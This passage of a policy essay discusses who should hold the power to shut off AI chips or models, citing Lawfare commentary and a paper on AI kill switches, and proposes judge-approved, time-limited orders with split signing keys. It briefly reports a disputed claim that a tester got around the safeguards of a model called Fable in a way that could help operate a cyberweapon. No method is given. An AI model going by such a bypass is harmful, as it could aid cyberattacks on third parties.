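Frazier (2026) writes in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the legal journal Lawfare, that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Rozenshtein, also in Lawfare, wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to treat advanced models as assets it can switch on and off. He notes that days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power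 to block dangerous models, based on outside assessment and with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

The facts behind the order were in dispute. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but restricted foreign nationals from every country. A chip regulator that could act on evidence this uncertain could stop a company's entire computing business over a disagreement between experts.

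*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) suggests questions for officials to answer before they order a shutdown: where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it has worked. In the renter's case, the answers point to the cloud provider instead of NVIDIA.

Dividing the power among several people would make abuse harder. BIS could assemble the evidence, a judge could approve any order that stopped a working chip, and two independent authorities could hold the signing keys. Each order could list serial numbers and expire after 30 days unless the judge renewed it, and the owner could get an appeal within a few days. In an emergency, officials could act first and go to the judge the next day. These steps would slow the regulator down, but a day's delay matters little when the licence is monthly.

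The grounds for an order are harder to settle than the procedure. Whether somebody moved a chip to a forbidden country is a question of fact that invoices, pings and inspections can help answer. Judges have decided cases about smuggled goods for centuries, so a government could reasonably begin with refusals for proven diversion. Deciding that a training run is too dangerous requires a prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet. A power to refuse dangerous uses would need a published definition of danger that a chip's owner could check before starting work, and nobody has yet written one that Anthropic and the White House would both have accepted in June.
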